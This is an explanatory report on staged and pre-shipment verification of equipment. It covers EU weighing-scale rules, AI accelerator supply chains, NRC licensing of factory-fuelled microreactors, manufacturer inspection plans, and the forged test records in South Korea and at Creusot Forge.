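# Staged and Pre-Shipment Verification of Hardware for Safety and Arms Control

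## What staged verification is and what it has to prove

Staged verification is the checking of equipment in two or more steps, at different places and times, with each step recorded so that the next can build on it. The early steps usually happen at the manufacturer's works before delivery, and the later ones where the equipment will be used. Buyers of industrial plant check equipment this way, and regulators may have to do the same for nuclear reactors built in factories. Arms inspectors have watched missiles leave the factory gate. The method is also used for chips that train artificial intelligence. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), a US licence of February 2026 lets the company ship small amounts of its H200 chip to certain Chinese customers, but only after an inspection in the United States. In all of these cases, the maker has to convince an outsider of something about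 the equipment, and a single test in one place is not enough.

### Why a shop scale may need two tests

The simplest legal model is the European Union's *Directive 2014/31/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which governs weighing scales that need an operator, such as a grocer's counter scale or a hospital's patient scale. These scales determine mass from the pull of gravity, which is stronger towards the poles and weaker at higher altitudes, so a scale that reads correctly in one town can read wrongly in another.

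WELMEC (2023), the association of European authorities for the law of measurement, works through a case. A manufacturer in Braunschweig, in northern Germany, makes a 15 kg retail scale with 5 g divisions for a customer in Uppsala, in Sweden. Gravity is 9.8125 m/s² in Braunschweig and about 9.8184 m/s² around Uppsala. If nobody adjusted the scale, its error at full load would be

15,000 g × (9.8184 − 9.8125) / 9.8125 ≈ 9 g,

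and the permitted error at that load is 7.5 g. The scale would pass in the factory and fail in the shop.

The European Union allows a scale to be assessed entirely at the maker's factory if it meets three conditions. Transport must not require anyone to dismantle the scale. Putting it into service must not require assembly or other installation work likely to affect its performance. And the maker must have taken gravity at the place of use into account, unless the scale is insensitive to it. Otherwise the assessment must take place where the scale will be used, although the maker of a gravity-sensitive scale may split it into two stages. The first stage covers the tests that don't depend on gravity, and the second, at the place of use, covers those that do. If a country is divided into gravity zones, the second stage can take place anywhere in the zone where the scale will be used.

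Whoever carries out the first stage must issue a certificate for each scale, with the data needed to identify it and a list of the tests done. If a different party will carry out the second stage, the scale must also bear the number of the "notified body" involved in the first, meaning an assessment organisation that a member state has put forward to the European Commission. The second party then does the remaining tests. The scale receives its CE marking, which shows that it conforms, only after those tests are done.

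The second party relies on the certificate and has no duty to repeat the first party's work, which is why the certificate has to be so specific. A certificate marked only "passed" would leave the second party guessing what remained to be checked. With a certificate for the model rather than the individual scale, the second party would not know whether the scale on the counter had ever been tested.

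The maker can also avoid the site visit. WELMEC describes how to adjust the scale at the works to the calculated gravity of a chosen zone, provided that variation within the zone accounts for no more than a third of the permitted error. For Uppsala, the maker picks latitudes 59° to 61° and altitudes up to 500 m. The reading could then shift by at most 0.48 of a division, against a limit of 0.5, so the entire assessment can happen in Braunschweig. But the assessment now relies on an assumption about where the scale will be used instead of a measurement there. If the customer moved the adjusted scale back to Braunschweig, it would read about 9 g low, and the factory records would not show the error.

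### The general parts

Much larger verification schemes have the same parts as the scale example. A *claim* is one checkable statement about the equipment, such as "this scale reads 15 kg to within 7.5 g in Uppsala" or "this chip's memory bandwidth is below the limit". The *verifier* is the party that the maker must convince, whether a buyer, a regulator, an inspectorate or another state. The *evidence package* is the set of test records, certificates and identity data that travels with a unit from stage to stage; for the scale, it can be a single certificate. *Release* is the decision that lets a unit move to the next stage. *Completion* is when every claim has been checked and the unit may go into use.

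The weighing rules have weak controls on release. Their two-stage provisions require no separate permission to ship, and the maker's incentive to finish verification is that the instrument lacks a CE mark until then. Other schemes control release more strictly. *Pre-shipment verification* is the set of checks a unit must pass before it may leave the factory or the exporting country. *Post-shipment verification* checks after delivery that the equipment is where its owner declared it to be and is what the maker shipped.

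In engineering, a *factory acceptance test* checks finished equipment against agreed criteria at the manufacturer's works. A *site acceptance test* follows installation and checks anything that transport could have changed or that could not be demonstrated at the factory. A verifier who wants to see the equipment before it is finished can ask for a *hold point*, a step past which work may not continue until the verifier signs off, or a *witness point*, a step the verifier may watch but that goes ahead even if the verifier is absent. The *chain of custody* is the unbroken record of who held a unit, where, and in what condition.

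Custody matters because a factory certificate describes hardware only as it was on the day of the test. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020) defines verification as confirming through objective evidence that a claim is true, and applies the word to events that have already occurred and results already obtained. It uses "validation" for claims about future use. To rely on the certificate at installation, the verifier therefore needs either a good record of what happened to the hardware after the test or a fresh check.

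### Maker, buyer and independent inspector

ISO sorts checks by who performs them. In a *first-party* check, the provider of the equipment examines its own product. In a *second-party* check, the examiner has a user's interest in the product, as a purchaser does. In a *third-party* check, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. ISO still counts a check by an outside firm as first-party if the firm acts for the provider and under its control.

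The European Union leaves the duty to assess a scale with the manufacturer because the manufacturer knows the product best, although its procedures also require a notified body to take part. *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes testing by the manufacturer as common in internal manufacturing and as the basis for a supplier's own declaration that a product complies. ANSI suggests third-party testing where, among other things, the risks of non-compliance are high.

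Governments are hard to place in these categories. ISO gives regulators as an example of a second party because they represent the public that uses the product, while *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency NIST, treats government as a fourth kind of actor with its own role. A rival state inspecting under a treaty is independent of the maker and does not want to use the equipment, so by definition it would count as a third party. But ISO distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome, and a rival state can hardly claim to be impartial. It is safer to ask separately who does the testing and who must believe the result.

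Inspecting at the factory has practical advantages, whoever does it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 46.4*, which governs purchases by US federal agencies, requires inspection at the source if inspecting anywhere else would mean uneconomical disassembly or destructive testing, or if the necessary instruments exist only at the source. It also requires this if making and shipping unacceptable goods, or waiting for corrections, would cause considerable loss. This last condition is especially relevant to AI hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* puts the price of one rack of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation at up to $8.8 million, so having to return one after delivery could be expensive. By contrast, US agencies check off-the-shelf goods on arrival if they need no technical inspection.

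### Four questions that need separate answers

When federal officials have inspected goods at the factory, they do not ordinarily inspect them again at the destination. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation they should still look for wrong quantities, damage in transit, and "possible substitution or fraud". A good test result, in other words, leaves open whether the crate holds the goods that passed. A verifier may have to answer four questions:

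- Does the unit meet its specification?
- Is it the same unit that the inspector tested?
- Is it where its owner declared it to be?
- Does it contain anything undeclared?

Staged verification has to answer several separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others. A smuggled AI chip can be genuine, meet its specification and match the serial number on its certificate, yet still be in the wrong country. A unit at the declared address can also be a substitute for the one that passed verification.

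The evidence for each claim also differs. Measurement shows whether the equipment meets its specification. Evidence of identity comes from serial numbers, seals and custody records, and in modern electronics also from *attestation*, a statement about a device's identity and firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware) that the device signs with a key held inside it. A buyer can easily confirm location because the goods are in front of him. This is much harder for a regulator or a foreign government, who will see the equipment after delivery only if somebody lets them in.

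Undeclared contents are the hardest of the four because there is no finite list of tests for them. Suppose a dishonest shopkeeper has a scale with a hidden circuit that adds a few grams whenever he presses a certain key. The scale will weigh an inspector's reference masses correctly wherever the inspector tests it. To find the circuit, someone has to open the case and know what should be inside. Taking a unit apart may leave it worthless, so inspectors will usually open only some. The verifier then depends on the *detection probability*, the chance that the checks find a violation of a stated size if there is one.

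### From wafer to cluster

An *AI accelerator* is a chip, such as a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A *training cluster* is many accelerators joined by a fast network so they can train one model together. The hardware passes through several factories, usually under different owners, on its way from raw silicon to a cluster.

Production begins at a foundry, which prints circuits onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is later sawn into separate dies. NVIDIA designs its chips and uses foundries, including TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea, to produce the wafers. The next step is packaging, for which NVIDIA uses a technique called CoWoS that mounts the processor die beside stacks of fast memory on a common base. It buys the memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Contract manufacturers then assemble, test and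 package the final products. The *2026 Annual Report* names Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet as companies that do this work.

The packaged chip is mounted on a circuit board, and the board goes into a server, which in current designs is a flat tray that slides into a rack. Who builds the tray seems to be changing. Tom's Hardware's *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers* relayed an unofficial forecast that, starting with Vera Rubin, NVIDIA would supply trays complete with processors and cooling. Server makers would then handle only rack integration, the rack's power and cooling supply, and the management software. If the forecast is right, they would no longer handle bare boards, and a verifier who wanted to see one would have to go to an earlier stage of the supply chain.

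In its Blackwell generation, NVIDIA joined 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors in a single liquid-cooled system. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, regard the Vera Rubin rack as "a single distributed accelerator". They count six NVIDIA chip designs in the platform, and only one is a GPU, so a declaration that covers GPUs alone would omit the other five. The last step takes place at the data centre. Supermicro, a server maker, offers a cluster building block of 1,152 GPUs in sixteen racks, and its staff manage the work from site survey to commissioning.

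At each step something goes out of sight and something else becomes testable for the first time.

| Step | Hard to see afterwards | First testable here |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer | Transistors, under layers of metal wiring | Basic electrical function of each die |
| Packaged chip | Connections between processor and memory | Full-speed arithmetic and memory bandwidth |
| Board and server tray | Contacts under the chip; markings under the cooling plate | Server firmware and links between chips |
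| Rack | Inside of each tray, behind coolant and power connections | All the rack's GPUs working as one system |
| Cluster | Any single unit among thousands | The network between racks and the speed of a whole training run |

The equipment is never both open to view and fully working at the same time. An inspector who comes early can see the parts but has to take their eventual performance on trust. Once the equipment is working, an inspector can measure its performance but must have it disassembled to see much else. If the European Union's rule for scales applied to clusters, a cluster could never be assessed entirely at the factory, because it has to be assembled on site before it goes into service.

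It is also unclear which factory that would be. The scale came from one address in Braunschweig, but the trade magazine Pipeline reports that suppliers in more than 350 factories across 30 countries are helping to build Vera Rubin systems. A rule that requires checks "before shipment" has to specify which shipment: the die's to the packaging plant, the tray's to the server maker, or the finished rack's to its owner.

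## Deciding which checks belong at the factory and which on site

A planner can divide the checks between factory and site by asking five questions about each claim made about the equipment. Can anyone observe the claimed property at the factory? Will later assembly hide it? Can transport or installation change it? Does it depend on the site? Could someone alter it afterwards without leaving a trace?

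The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, has had to settle most of these questions in writing because many reactor parts cannot be reached after installation. Much of its reasoning appears in *Advanced Reactor Content of Application Project* (2024), its staff guidance on what to check after manufacture and after construction.

### Taking the claims one at a time

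Some properties have to be checked on site because they don't exist at the factory. A manufacturer can measure how much water a pump moves on a test bench, but the flow through a particular plant's pipes can be measured only after the pipes are installed.

Other properties can be checked only at the factory. One example in the NRC guidance is the structures inside a reactor vessel, which are impractical to reach after installation. The vendor measures them, writes the test record and passes it to the plant's owner. The work on site is then little more than receiving and installing the component.

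For properties that transport or installation might change, the guidance's default is to check the "as-built" condition, the state of a component once it is installed in its final location. A factory measurement can replace the site check if there is a technical justification and "subsequent fabrication, handling, installation, and testing do not alter the properties". Anyone who wants to skip the site check therefore has to show that nothing after the factory measurement could have changed the property, which is easy for the composition of a steel casing but much harder for the alignment of a shaft.

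Equipment whose performance depends on the site doesn't always need a full test there. The maker of a shop scale can adjust it for a gravity zone, and a maker of safety equipment can test for a range of conditions, leaving a check on site to confirm that local conditions fall within that range. The NRC treats earthquakes this way. A test or calculation establishes how much shaking the equipment can take, and a later check confirms that the installed equipment, including the anchorages that fix it to the building, stays within those limits.

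The last question is how likely the item is to change after the check. A weld will probably stay as the inspector left it, but anyone with access can change a software setting in a minute. Under the guidance, once checks have shown that a system is properly built, quality assurance and configuration management (control of every change to the plant) must keep it that way until the NRC gives its approval. If those controls are weak, the check should come as late as possible, even if the factory could have done it well.

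The answers can conflict when, for example, a weld deep inside a vessel may be out of reach after assembly but could crack on a rough journey. Neither a factory check nor a site check is then enough to verify the claim alone. The planner can combine the factory record with evidence about the journey, or look for a site test that would reveal the damage indirectly, such as filling the vessel with water under pressure. If either place would do, the choice usually depends on cost. The factory has the tools to repair a fault, so it makes sense to check there first and repeat only the cheap checks on site.

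For a few claims, testing the actual unit would ruin it or cost too much. In certain situations the NRC accepts a *type test*, in which the tester examines one or more samples and the result qualifies other components of the same type from the same manufacturer. Every unit then needs an additional check that it is the same as the sample.

For a motor-driven pump that removes heat from a reactor after shutdown, the questions might divide the work as follows.

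| Claim about the pump | What decides the matter | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| The impeller has the specified dimensions | The closed casing will hide it | Factory, at a hold point before closing |
| The casing is made of the specified steel | Transport can't change it, and insulation will cover it | Factory |
| The pump delivers its rated flow | A test bench can show it, but the plant's pipes affect the result | Factory, then site |
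| The pump would survive the design earthquake | Shaking could damage the unit, and the anchorage exists only on site | Type test on a sample, then anchorage on site |
| Its power cables run apart from the backup pump's | The cables don't exist at the factory | Site |
| It starts at the right signal | Anyone with access could change the setting | Site, as late as possible |

### What the NRC must find before fuel goes in

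US regulations offer two long-established routes to licensing a reactor. Under Part 50 of the NRC's rules, a company obtains a construction permit, builds the plant, and receives an operating licence after the NRC finds that construction is substantially complete and follows the permit. Under Part 52, the NRC can issue a combined licence for construction and operation before the plant exists, so it has no second licence to withhold if the finished plant differs from the approved design.

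*Inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria*, or ITAAC, fill that gap. Each item pairs a check with the result required to pass. An inspection can be a visual or physical examination, or a review of records based on such an examination. A test operates the equipment or puts it under specified conditions, and an analysis is a calculation or engineering evaluation.

The applicant proposes the ITAAC in its licence application. They must be "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that a plant that passes them all has been built, and can be operated, as the licence requires. The NRC then makes them conditions of the combined licence. This sets the pass mark before anyone has a result to defend, and changing it later would mean changing the licence.

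The NRC staff want acceptance criteria to be objective and unambiguous, with numerical values for performance where possible. Some properties don't reduce to a number, however. For the arrangement of piping and structures, the guidance's example criterion is that a report "exists" and concludes that the plant meets its design commitments. An engineer compares the pipes with the design, writes the report, and the item passes. A careless report would satisfy the literal criterion as well as a careful one, so the guidance tells NRC reviewers to check the controls on how the report is written.

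The company that will operate the reactor is responsible for completing every item, although vendors may carry out some of the tests. A manufacturing licence, under the eCFR's *Subpart F—Manufacturing Licenses*, authorises a company to build reactors in a factory for sites that its application doesn't identify. The manufacturer proposes the ITAAC and may do much of the testing there before anyone knows who the operator will be. The operator can rely on those results but still has to verify that all the items are complete.

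The rest of the procedure is a countdown to fuel loading, which the NRC has historically treated as the start of operation. The NRC's *Micro-Reactor Licensing and Deployment Considerations* (2024) sets out the steps:

- During construction, the licensee sends the NRC its schedules for the ITAAC and notifies it as items are completed, under a rule numbered 10 CFR 52.99.
- At least 270 days before the planned loading date, the licensee tells the NRC the date, and it updates the schedule every 30 days after that.
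- At least 180 days before loading, the NRC publishes a notice of intended operation. Members of the public then have 60 days to request a hearing on whether the plant meets its acceptance criteria, or will meet them once complete.
- Before operation begins, the Commission must find that the acceptance criteria are met.

If the NRC publishes its notice exactly 180 days before fuel loading, the period for requesting a hearing closes 120 days before loading, when work may still be going on. A hearing can therefore concern whether the plant "on completion will comply". The faster hearing tracks that the NRC adopted in November 2026 don't apply to these proceedings, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

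ITAAC stop at fuel loading because some properties can be measured only afterwards. The operator then starts the first chain reaction, tests the reactor at low power, and raises the power in steps. No one can measure how quickly the real core shuts down until this stage. Under the NRC guidance, the operator should order the tests so that the plant's safety never depends entirely on untested equipment. The same rule suits any staged scheme in which the last checks require the equipment to run.

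### Reactors that arrive with their fuel inside

Microreactors don't fit this sequence. The NRC staff expect them to produce from several megawatts to a few tens of megawatts of heat and to contain about one per cent or less of the radioactive material in a typical large reactor. Some developers want to build them in series, load the fuel at the factory, run a short test and then ship them to their sites. In some designs the whole plant fits into one or more transportable containers. In others the factory makes a core module, which workers connect to permanent buildings and machinery on site.

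Loading fuel and testing reactors at the factory has practical advantages. In *Summary of Factory Fueling and Testing Risks*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report, Vaddi and Huning (2025) observe that incorrectly installed fuel is much easier to correct there than at a remote mine or military base. The NRC staff add that a factory crew would quickly gain experience by handling fuel for many reactors, whereas fuel handling would be unusual at each deployment site.

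But if operation begins with fuel loading, a factory-fuelled reactor is already operating when it leaves the factory. It would have started before the Commission could make its finding about the site. It also couldn't be shipped, since US rules don't provide for transporting an operating reactor. The safety rules for operating reactors assume a fixed site, and keeping an active protection system working during transport might not be practical.

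In January 2024, the staff presented the problem to the Commission in the paper SECY-24-0008. For each of three questions, they offered one option close to existing practice and one new approach, and recommended the new approach.

| Question | Existing practice | New approach |
|---|---|---|
| Is a fuelled module in operation? | 1a: Yes | 1b: Not while it has features that prevent a chain reaction |
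| What authorises fuel loading at the factory? | 2a: A full reactor licence | 2b: A licence to possess nuclear material, alongside the manufacturing licence |
| Which safety rules cover test runs at the factory? | 3a: Those for power reactors | 3b: Mostly those for non-power reactors, such as research reactors |

Option 1b depends on "features to preclude criticality", which must prevent the module from sustaining a chain reaction under any conditions, including the failure of one part or of several parts from a common cause. The staff's examples are bolts, locks or welds that fix the control elements in place, disconnected control drives, and extra neutron absorbers. Installing or removing these features must require a significant and deliberate modification, so that nobody could start the reactor by accident.

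The staff proposed treating the removal of these features as the start of operation. They considered this the best equivalent of loading fuel into an ordinary reactor, because each is a distinct act that makes a complete reactor able to sustain a chain reaction. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, made a similar proposal in 1970, which would have let builders load unused fuel under a construction permit. It dropped the idea a year later because the change would have saved little time and might have complicated licensing. The saving could be much larger with factory production, since requiring a full reactor licence for every module would be a heavy burden on a factory that only loads fuel.

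Moving the start of operation also affects the public's right to a hearing. US law ties the 180-day notice to the first loading of fuel by the holder of the combined licence. If the factory has already loaded the fuel, the licence holder never does so at the site, and on a plain reading the NRC would not have to give the public notice. The staff recommended counting the 180 days back from the planned removal of the features instead. Under this policy, the operator can't remove them until the Commission has found that the acceptance criteria are met.

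Option 3b covers reactors that run before they ship. NRC staff expect a factory test to last a few days or less, at a power of between a few kilowatts and several tens of megawatts. The manufacturer would still need a construction permit and operating licence for the test, and would refit the features before shipment. Under the NRC guidance, the factory's licence would list the tests to perform there, the site's licence would list the rest, and the two lists together would have to cover the whole programme.

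On 17 June 2025 the Commission approved options 1b, 2b and 3b with conditions, as recorded in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025). Modules in transit must have at least some physical measure against a chain reaction, especially after a factory test. The staff's guidance must not contradict the "double contingency" principle for handling nuclear material, under which an accidental chain reaction should require at least two unlikely and independent changes. Once the features are back in place for transport, it must be clear that the reactor's licence does not authorise operation at power. The options based on existing practice remain available case by case.

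### What the rules adopted in 2026 add

The Commission's decision interpreted existing rules, whereas Part 53, a new and optional licensing framework, puts factory fuelling into the regulations. Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026). The law firm Orrick called the permission to ship fuelled reactors a "seismic shift" in *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). An earlier draft of the framework, described by Vaddi and Huning, required at least two independent physical mechanisms, each able to prevent a chain reaction by itself.

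Part 53 is stricter in one respect than the staff's 2024 proposal. The staff had concluded that a set of additional safety requirements for holders of large quantities of nuclear material would not apply to a factory licensed only to load fuel. The rule text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, does apply them to factory loading. The factory must also have its procedures, equipment and personnel in place before any fuel arrives, along with programmes for physical security and cybersecurity.

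In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets developers support a commercial application with test data from demonstration reactors run under the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Developers must identify every difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. This resembles a type test in which the sample is a whole reactor.

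The rules are still changing. The NRC has proposed a separate framework for microreactors, Part 57, and in July 2026 it proposed a rewrite of Parts 50 and 52. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency aimed to have the final rewrite ready for the Commission around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

Practice lags behind the rules. The developer Radiant has applied for a licence to receive, store and prepare fuel at a site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for its one-megawatt Kaleidos reactor. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that by late November 2026 the NRC had completed its environmental review but had not granted the licence. Radiant would need separate licences to put the fuel into reactors or to test the reactors.

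### Shipping equipment that cannot yet run

Under the microreactor policy, a manufacturer can ship equipment in an inoperable state, and the owner makes it operable only after the site checks are done. The same principle applies well beyond nuclear power. A shop scale works without its CE marking, so only the law prevents a shopkeeper from using it early, but a reactor can't run with its control elements bolted down. Shipping equipment in an inoperable state lets the factory finish most of its work first, while the verifier keeps control over the step that makes the equipment operable. The owner also has a strong reason to complete the checks, because an expensive machine sits idle until they are done.

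The disabling features add at least three claims to verify: that the factory installed them correctly, that they arrived intact, and that the site crew removed them completely. They can also interfere with other checks. While bolts hold the control elements in place, nobody on site can test whether the elements still move freely after the journey. Free movement has to be tested at the factory before the bolts go in, or during startup after the Commission has made its finding.

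Legal procedure adds more work. Many NRC regulations use the first loading of fuel as a deadline for requirements such as emergency plans and staff training. For each regulation, the NRC staff had to look for another milestone that served the same purpose, and operators may need exemptions from rules they can't follow as written. Any scheme that changes when equipment "starts" will require the same work, because a rule tied to the old starting point may otherwise never apply.

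Waiting has drawbacks too. The NRC's *Nth-of-a-Kind Microreactor Licensing and Deployment Considerations* (2025) estimates that licensing a repeat of an approved microreactor could take as little as about seven months, while preparing the site might take days, weeks or a few months. A factory may also build a module in much less than 180 days. If the factory needed a combined licence of its own to load fuel, its managers would want the NRC to publish the notice before they started building. The public would then have to decide whether to challenge the compliance of a reactor that didn't yet exist. The NRC staff counted this as a disadvantage of option 2a.

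The principle fails against an owner who is willing to break the rules and can undo the disabling features alone. The options in the staff's paper don't cover security, and bolts and welds only protect against an accidental start. An owner with tools and time could remove the bolts and welds before the Commission had found anything. A US company is unlikely to try, because it would risk its licence. A verifier without that leverage would need features that leave a visible trace when removed, or that require something only the verifier can supply, as in proposals for AI accelerators that need a licence to run.

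Disabling the equipment also doesn't protect against dangers that don't come from running it. Someone could steal nuclear fuel from a reactor that can't start, so Part 53 requires security programmes to be in place before the fuel reaches the factory.

Once the features come out, the verifier loses this source of control. Only ordinary oversight can then show whether the reactor remains as the NRC approved it, and that oversight may be limited at a small remote site. In the NRC's *Oversight and Inspection Strategies for Microreactors During Operational Phase* (2025), a discussion paper that doesn't represent the agency's official position, staff thought it unlikely that such sites would justify permanent resident inspectors. They expected to rely on periodic visits and remote monitoring, with more inspection during riskier work such as installation or refuelling.

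## Relying on the manufacturer's own inspection

A factory check can replace a site check only if the verifier trusts the factory's record. That record usually comes from the manufacturer's employees or from a laboratory the manufacturer pays. Buyers accept this because the manufacturer has the instruments and the access, and because watching every weld would require a second workforce. But investigators in South Korea, France and Japan have found false or incomplete test records that buyers had accepted for years.

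### From the approved design to the release note

*Procurement Engineering and Supply Chain Guidelines in Support of Operation and Maintenance* (2016), an International Atomic Energy Agency guide for companies that run nuclear plants, describes a strict version of the factory stage. The motor-driven pump that removes heat from a reactor after shutdown can again serve as the example.

Before placing the order, the plant's operator approves the design and sends auditors to the maker to examine its *quality system*, meaning its procedures for controlling drawings, materials, test instruments and records. An audit can show that the maker can build the pump properly, but not that it did so. The IAEA therefore recommends further checks where the audit did not cover something or where the operator has heard of problems with the maker's products.

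After winning the contract, the manufacturer writes an *inspection and test plan*. The plan lists every check in order, with the procedure, the result needed to pass, the person responsible and the kind of record to keep. It also names who has authority to accept the finished product. The operator's engineer should accept the plan before manufacture begins, because an unplanned check may be impossible once the casing is closed. Like the ITAAC for a whole reactor, the plan sets the criteria for passing in advance.

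The manufacturer's own staff do most of the checks, and the plan shows where the operator wants further assurance. The IAEA recommends using hold points, such as the one for the impeller, sparingly because a late inspector delays production. A witness point only requires the manufacturer to give notice. At a *review point*, an engineer studies the results of a test before the next stage of work begins and does not need to visit.

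*Material certificates* cover what the maker bought from others. For example, the mill that supplied the steel for a pump casing certifies the steel's composition and strength. Under the European standard EN 10204, the weakest document is a declaration that the goods match the order, without test results. A type 3.1 certificate gives test results for the goods supplied, and a mill representative independent of the production department signs it. For type 3.2, the purchaser's inspector or an official inspector signs as well. If the pump maker passes the certificate on without repeating the tests, the operator relies on a mill it may never have visited.

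The factory acceptance test then runs the finished pump on a test bench, normally with the operator's representative present. The agreed procedure specifies the exact configuration and software version, because a result for one version may not hold for another. For a control system, the test covers hardware and software together, including the response to a power failure, and may include attempts to break into the system. The IAEA recommends that the people who will later test the equipment on site attend the factory test, so that they can raise objections before the equipment ships.

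If the pump fails the test, the maker records the cause, corrects it and repeats every part of the test that the fault or the repair could have affected. When a defect is too expensive to remove, the operator's engineers decide whether to accept the part as it is, have it repaired or reject it. The file for a large forging can therefore contain several declared departures from the specification and still be in order.

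The last document releases the equipment for shipment. The ITER Organization, which is building an experimental fusion reactor in France, has separate written requirements for its contractors' inspection plans, defect handling and *release notes*. The complete evidence package for the pump might look like this.

| Document | What it covers | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Audit report | The maker's quality system | Operator's auditor |
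| Inspection and test plan | Every check and its pass mark | Maker and operator's engineer; each inspector signs for the checks done |
| Material certificates | Composition and strength of the steel | Steel mill's representative, sometimes with an outside inspector |
| Hold-point record | Impeller dimensions before closing | Maker's inspector and operator's inspector |
| Factory acceptance test report | Performance on the test bench | Maker's test engineer, with operator's representative as witness |
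| Defect reports | Departures from the specification and their treatment | Maker's quality department; operator's engineer for any defect left in place |
| Release note | Serial number and list of documents | Maker's quality manager and operator's representative |

The outside signatures are not all equally strong evidence, because the operator's inspector has seen the impeller, while the engineer who accepts the material certificate has only read that document.

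### How much to delegate

The IAEA suggests stationing resident staff at the factory when critical equipment is assembled far from the plant. A resident sees ordinary working days as well as the ones the factory has prepared for, and can attend a hold point without delaying production. The drawbacks are the cost and the risk that an inspector who has spent years among the same colleagues will hesitate to stop their work. Residents also have to be careful about giving orders, because if they tell a contractor how to do work that is the contractor's responsibility, legal liability for the consequences can pass to the buyer. The IAEA advises them to ask probing questions instead.

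An independent inspector can serve many workshops and many buyers. Under the pressure-vessel code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), the maker hires an accredited inspection agency, often an insurance company. The agency's *authorized inspector* checks the vessel during manufacture, witnesses the final pressure test and signs the data report alongside the maker. A customer who knows nothing about welding can then rely on the inspector's signature. The agency has a conflict of interest because the maker pays it, but if it also insures the vessel, it has a reason to be strict.

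Periodic audits cost less, because one visit can cover everything a factory makes. The NRC inspects some suppliers of reactor parts itself but leaves routine audits to the plant owners who buy from them. One NRC procedure for inspecting a licensee's quality programme includes checking whether a reorganisation has changed the relationship between senior managers and the staff who oversee quality. Buyers often inspect only a sample of the goods from a supplier that has passed an audit, which reduces later work. But if the supplier deceived the auditors, the buyer misses the problem and then inspects the goods less closely.

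The maker's declaration alone is enough for simple goods that the buyer can test on arrival and return if they fail. The IAEA recommends inspection at the factory when an item is vital to safety, complex, or hard to test after delivery, or when nobody has audited the supplier's quality system directly. It singles out electronic equipment because tampering is difficult to detect after delivery, so inspectors should also verify that the maker designs and builds this equipment in a secure environment.

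### Forged certificates in South Korea

On 5 November 2012, the South Korean government announced that the state-owned Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, which operated the country's 23 reactors, had received parts with forged quality certificates. World Nuclear News' *Korea probes forged quality certificates* (2012) reported that eight suppliers had forged about 60 certificates covering 7,682 components delivered from 2003 to 2012. The components were not critical to safety, but two reactors shut down while workers replaced the parts.

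The warranty certificates should have been the independent check. According to Power Magazine, reactor components needed one from any of 12 international organisations that the government recognised. The suppliers bypassed the testers by forging the certificates. KHNP could have detected the forgeries by asking the organisation named on each certificate whether it had issued the document.

A more serious case followed in April 2013, when a tip-off led the authorities to look at control cables, which carry signals to a reactor's control systems in an accident. The cables had failed their safety tests but received certificates anyway, according to Physics Today's *South Korea shuts down reactors for falsified safety certifications* (2013). In World Nuclear News' *New component issues idle Korean reactors*, the head of the nuclear regulator said that an employee of a Korean testing institute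 had forged a result and attributed it to an institute overseas. The cables were in four reactors and two more that were nearly complete, and the regulator refused to let the four run until KHNP had replaced the cables.

The authorities then checked the test documents for the whole fleet. They found 277 forgeries among 22,000 documents for 20 reactors, and 2,010 among 218,000 for eight more, five of them under construction, according to World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*. About one document in a hundred was forged. An auditor who picked 30 at random would have had roughly a 75 per cent chance of seeing no forgery, and might not have recognised one that was in the sample.

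A former chief executive of KHNP was among the people indicted. *South Korean nuclear scandal growing* (Physics Today, 2013) reports that investigators also found bribes to company officials for accepting substandard parts, and suggests that close ties between power companies, suppliers and testing companies were partly to blame. A stricter certificate would not have helped much where the buyer's own officials took bribes, because the person checking it had a reason to let the parts through.

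### Missing results at Creusot Forge

Creusot Forge, a plant in eastern France that belonged to the nuclear group Areva, made heavy steel parts for reactors. In late 2014, an anomaly came to light in the pressure vessel of a new reactor at Flamanville, in Normandy. The anomaly was in the composition of the steel in parts of the vessel's closure head and bottom head, according to *Manufacturing quality at Creusot Forge*, by the French nuclear safety regulator, ASN. ASN then asked Areva to review the quality of the forge's work.

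Areva's first review went back only to 2010, and ASN rejected it as too superficial. In April 2016, after a broader review, Areva reported irregularities in the manufacturing checks on about 400 parts made since 1965, about 50 of which appeared to be in service in French nuclear plants (ASN, 2016). The production files contained inconsistencies, alterations and omissions about manufacturing conditions or test results.

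The customer and the regulator read the file but did not catch the irregularities. According to ASN's *Irregularities detected in Areva's Creusot Forge plant*, some information about forging, heat treatment, mechanical tests and chemical analyses never reached the forge's customer or ASN. A file that leaves out a bad result can look complete. Asking the issuer to confirm the document would have worked against the Korean suppliers, but not here, because the issuer was the forge. To find the omissions, someone had to compare the records the forge had sent out with those it had kept.

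ASN's *Areva NP's Creusot Forge Plant* later listed 87 irregularities affecting reactors in operation and 20 affecting equipment for the Flamanville reactor, along with a few in other equipment. EDF, the utility that runs the French reactors, concluded that the 87 had no consequences for safety. ASN did its own assessment, starting with the 23 cases that seemed most serious. It agreed with EDF on 21 and was still examining another. In the remaining case, which involved a steam generator at the Fessenheim plant, ASN suspended the test certificate, and the reactor had to stay shut.

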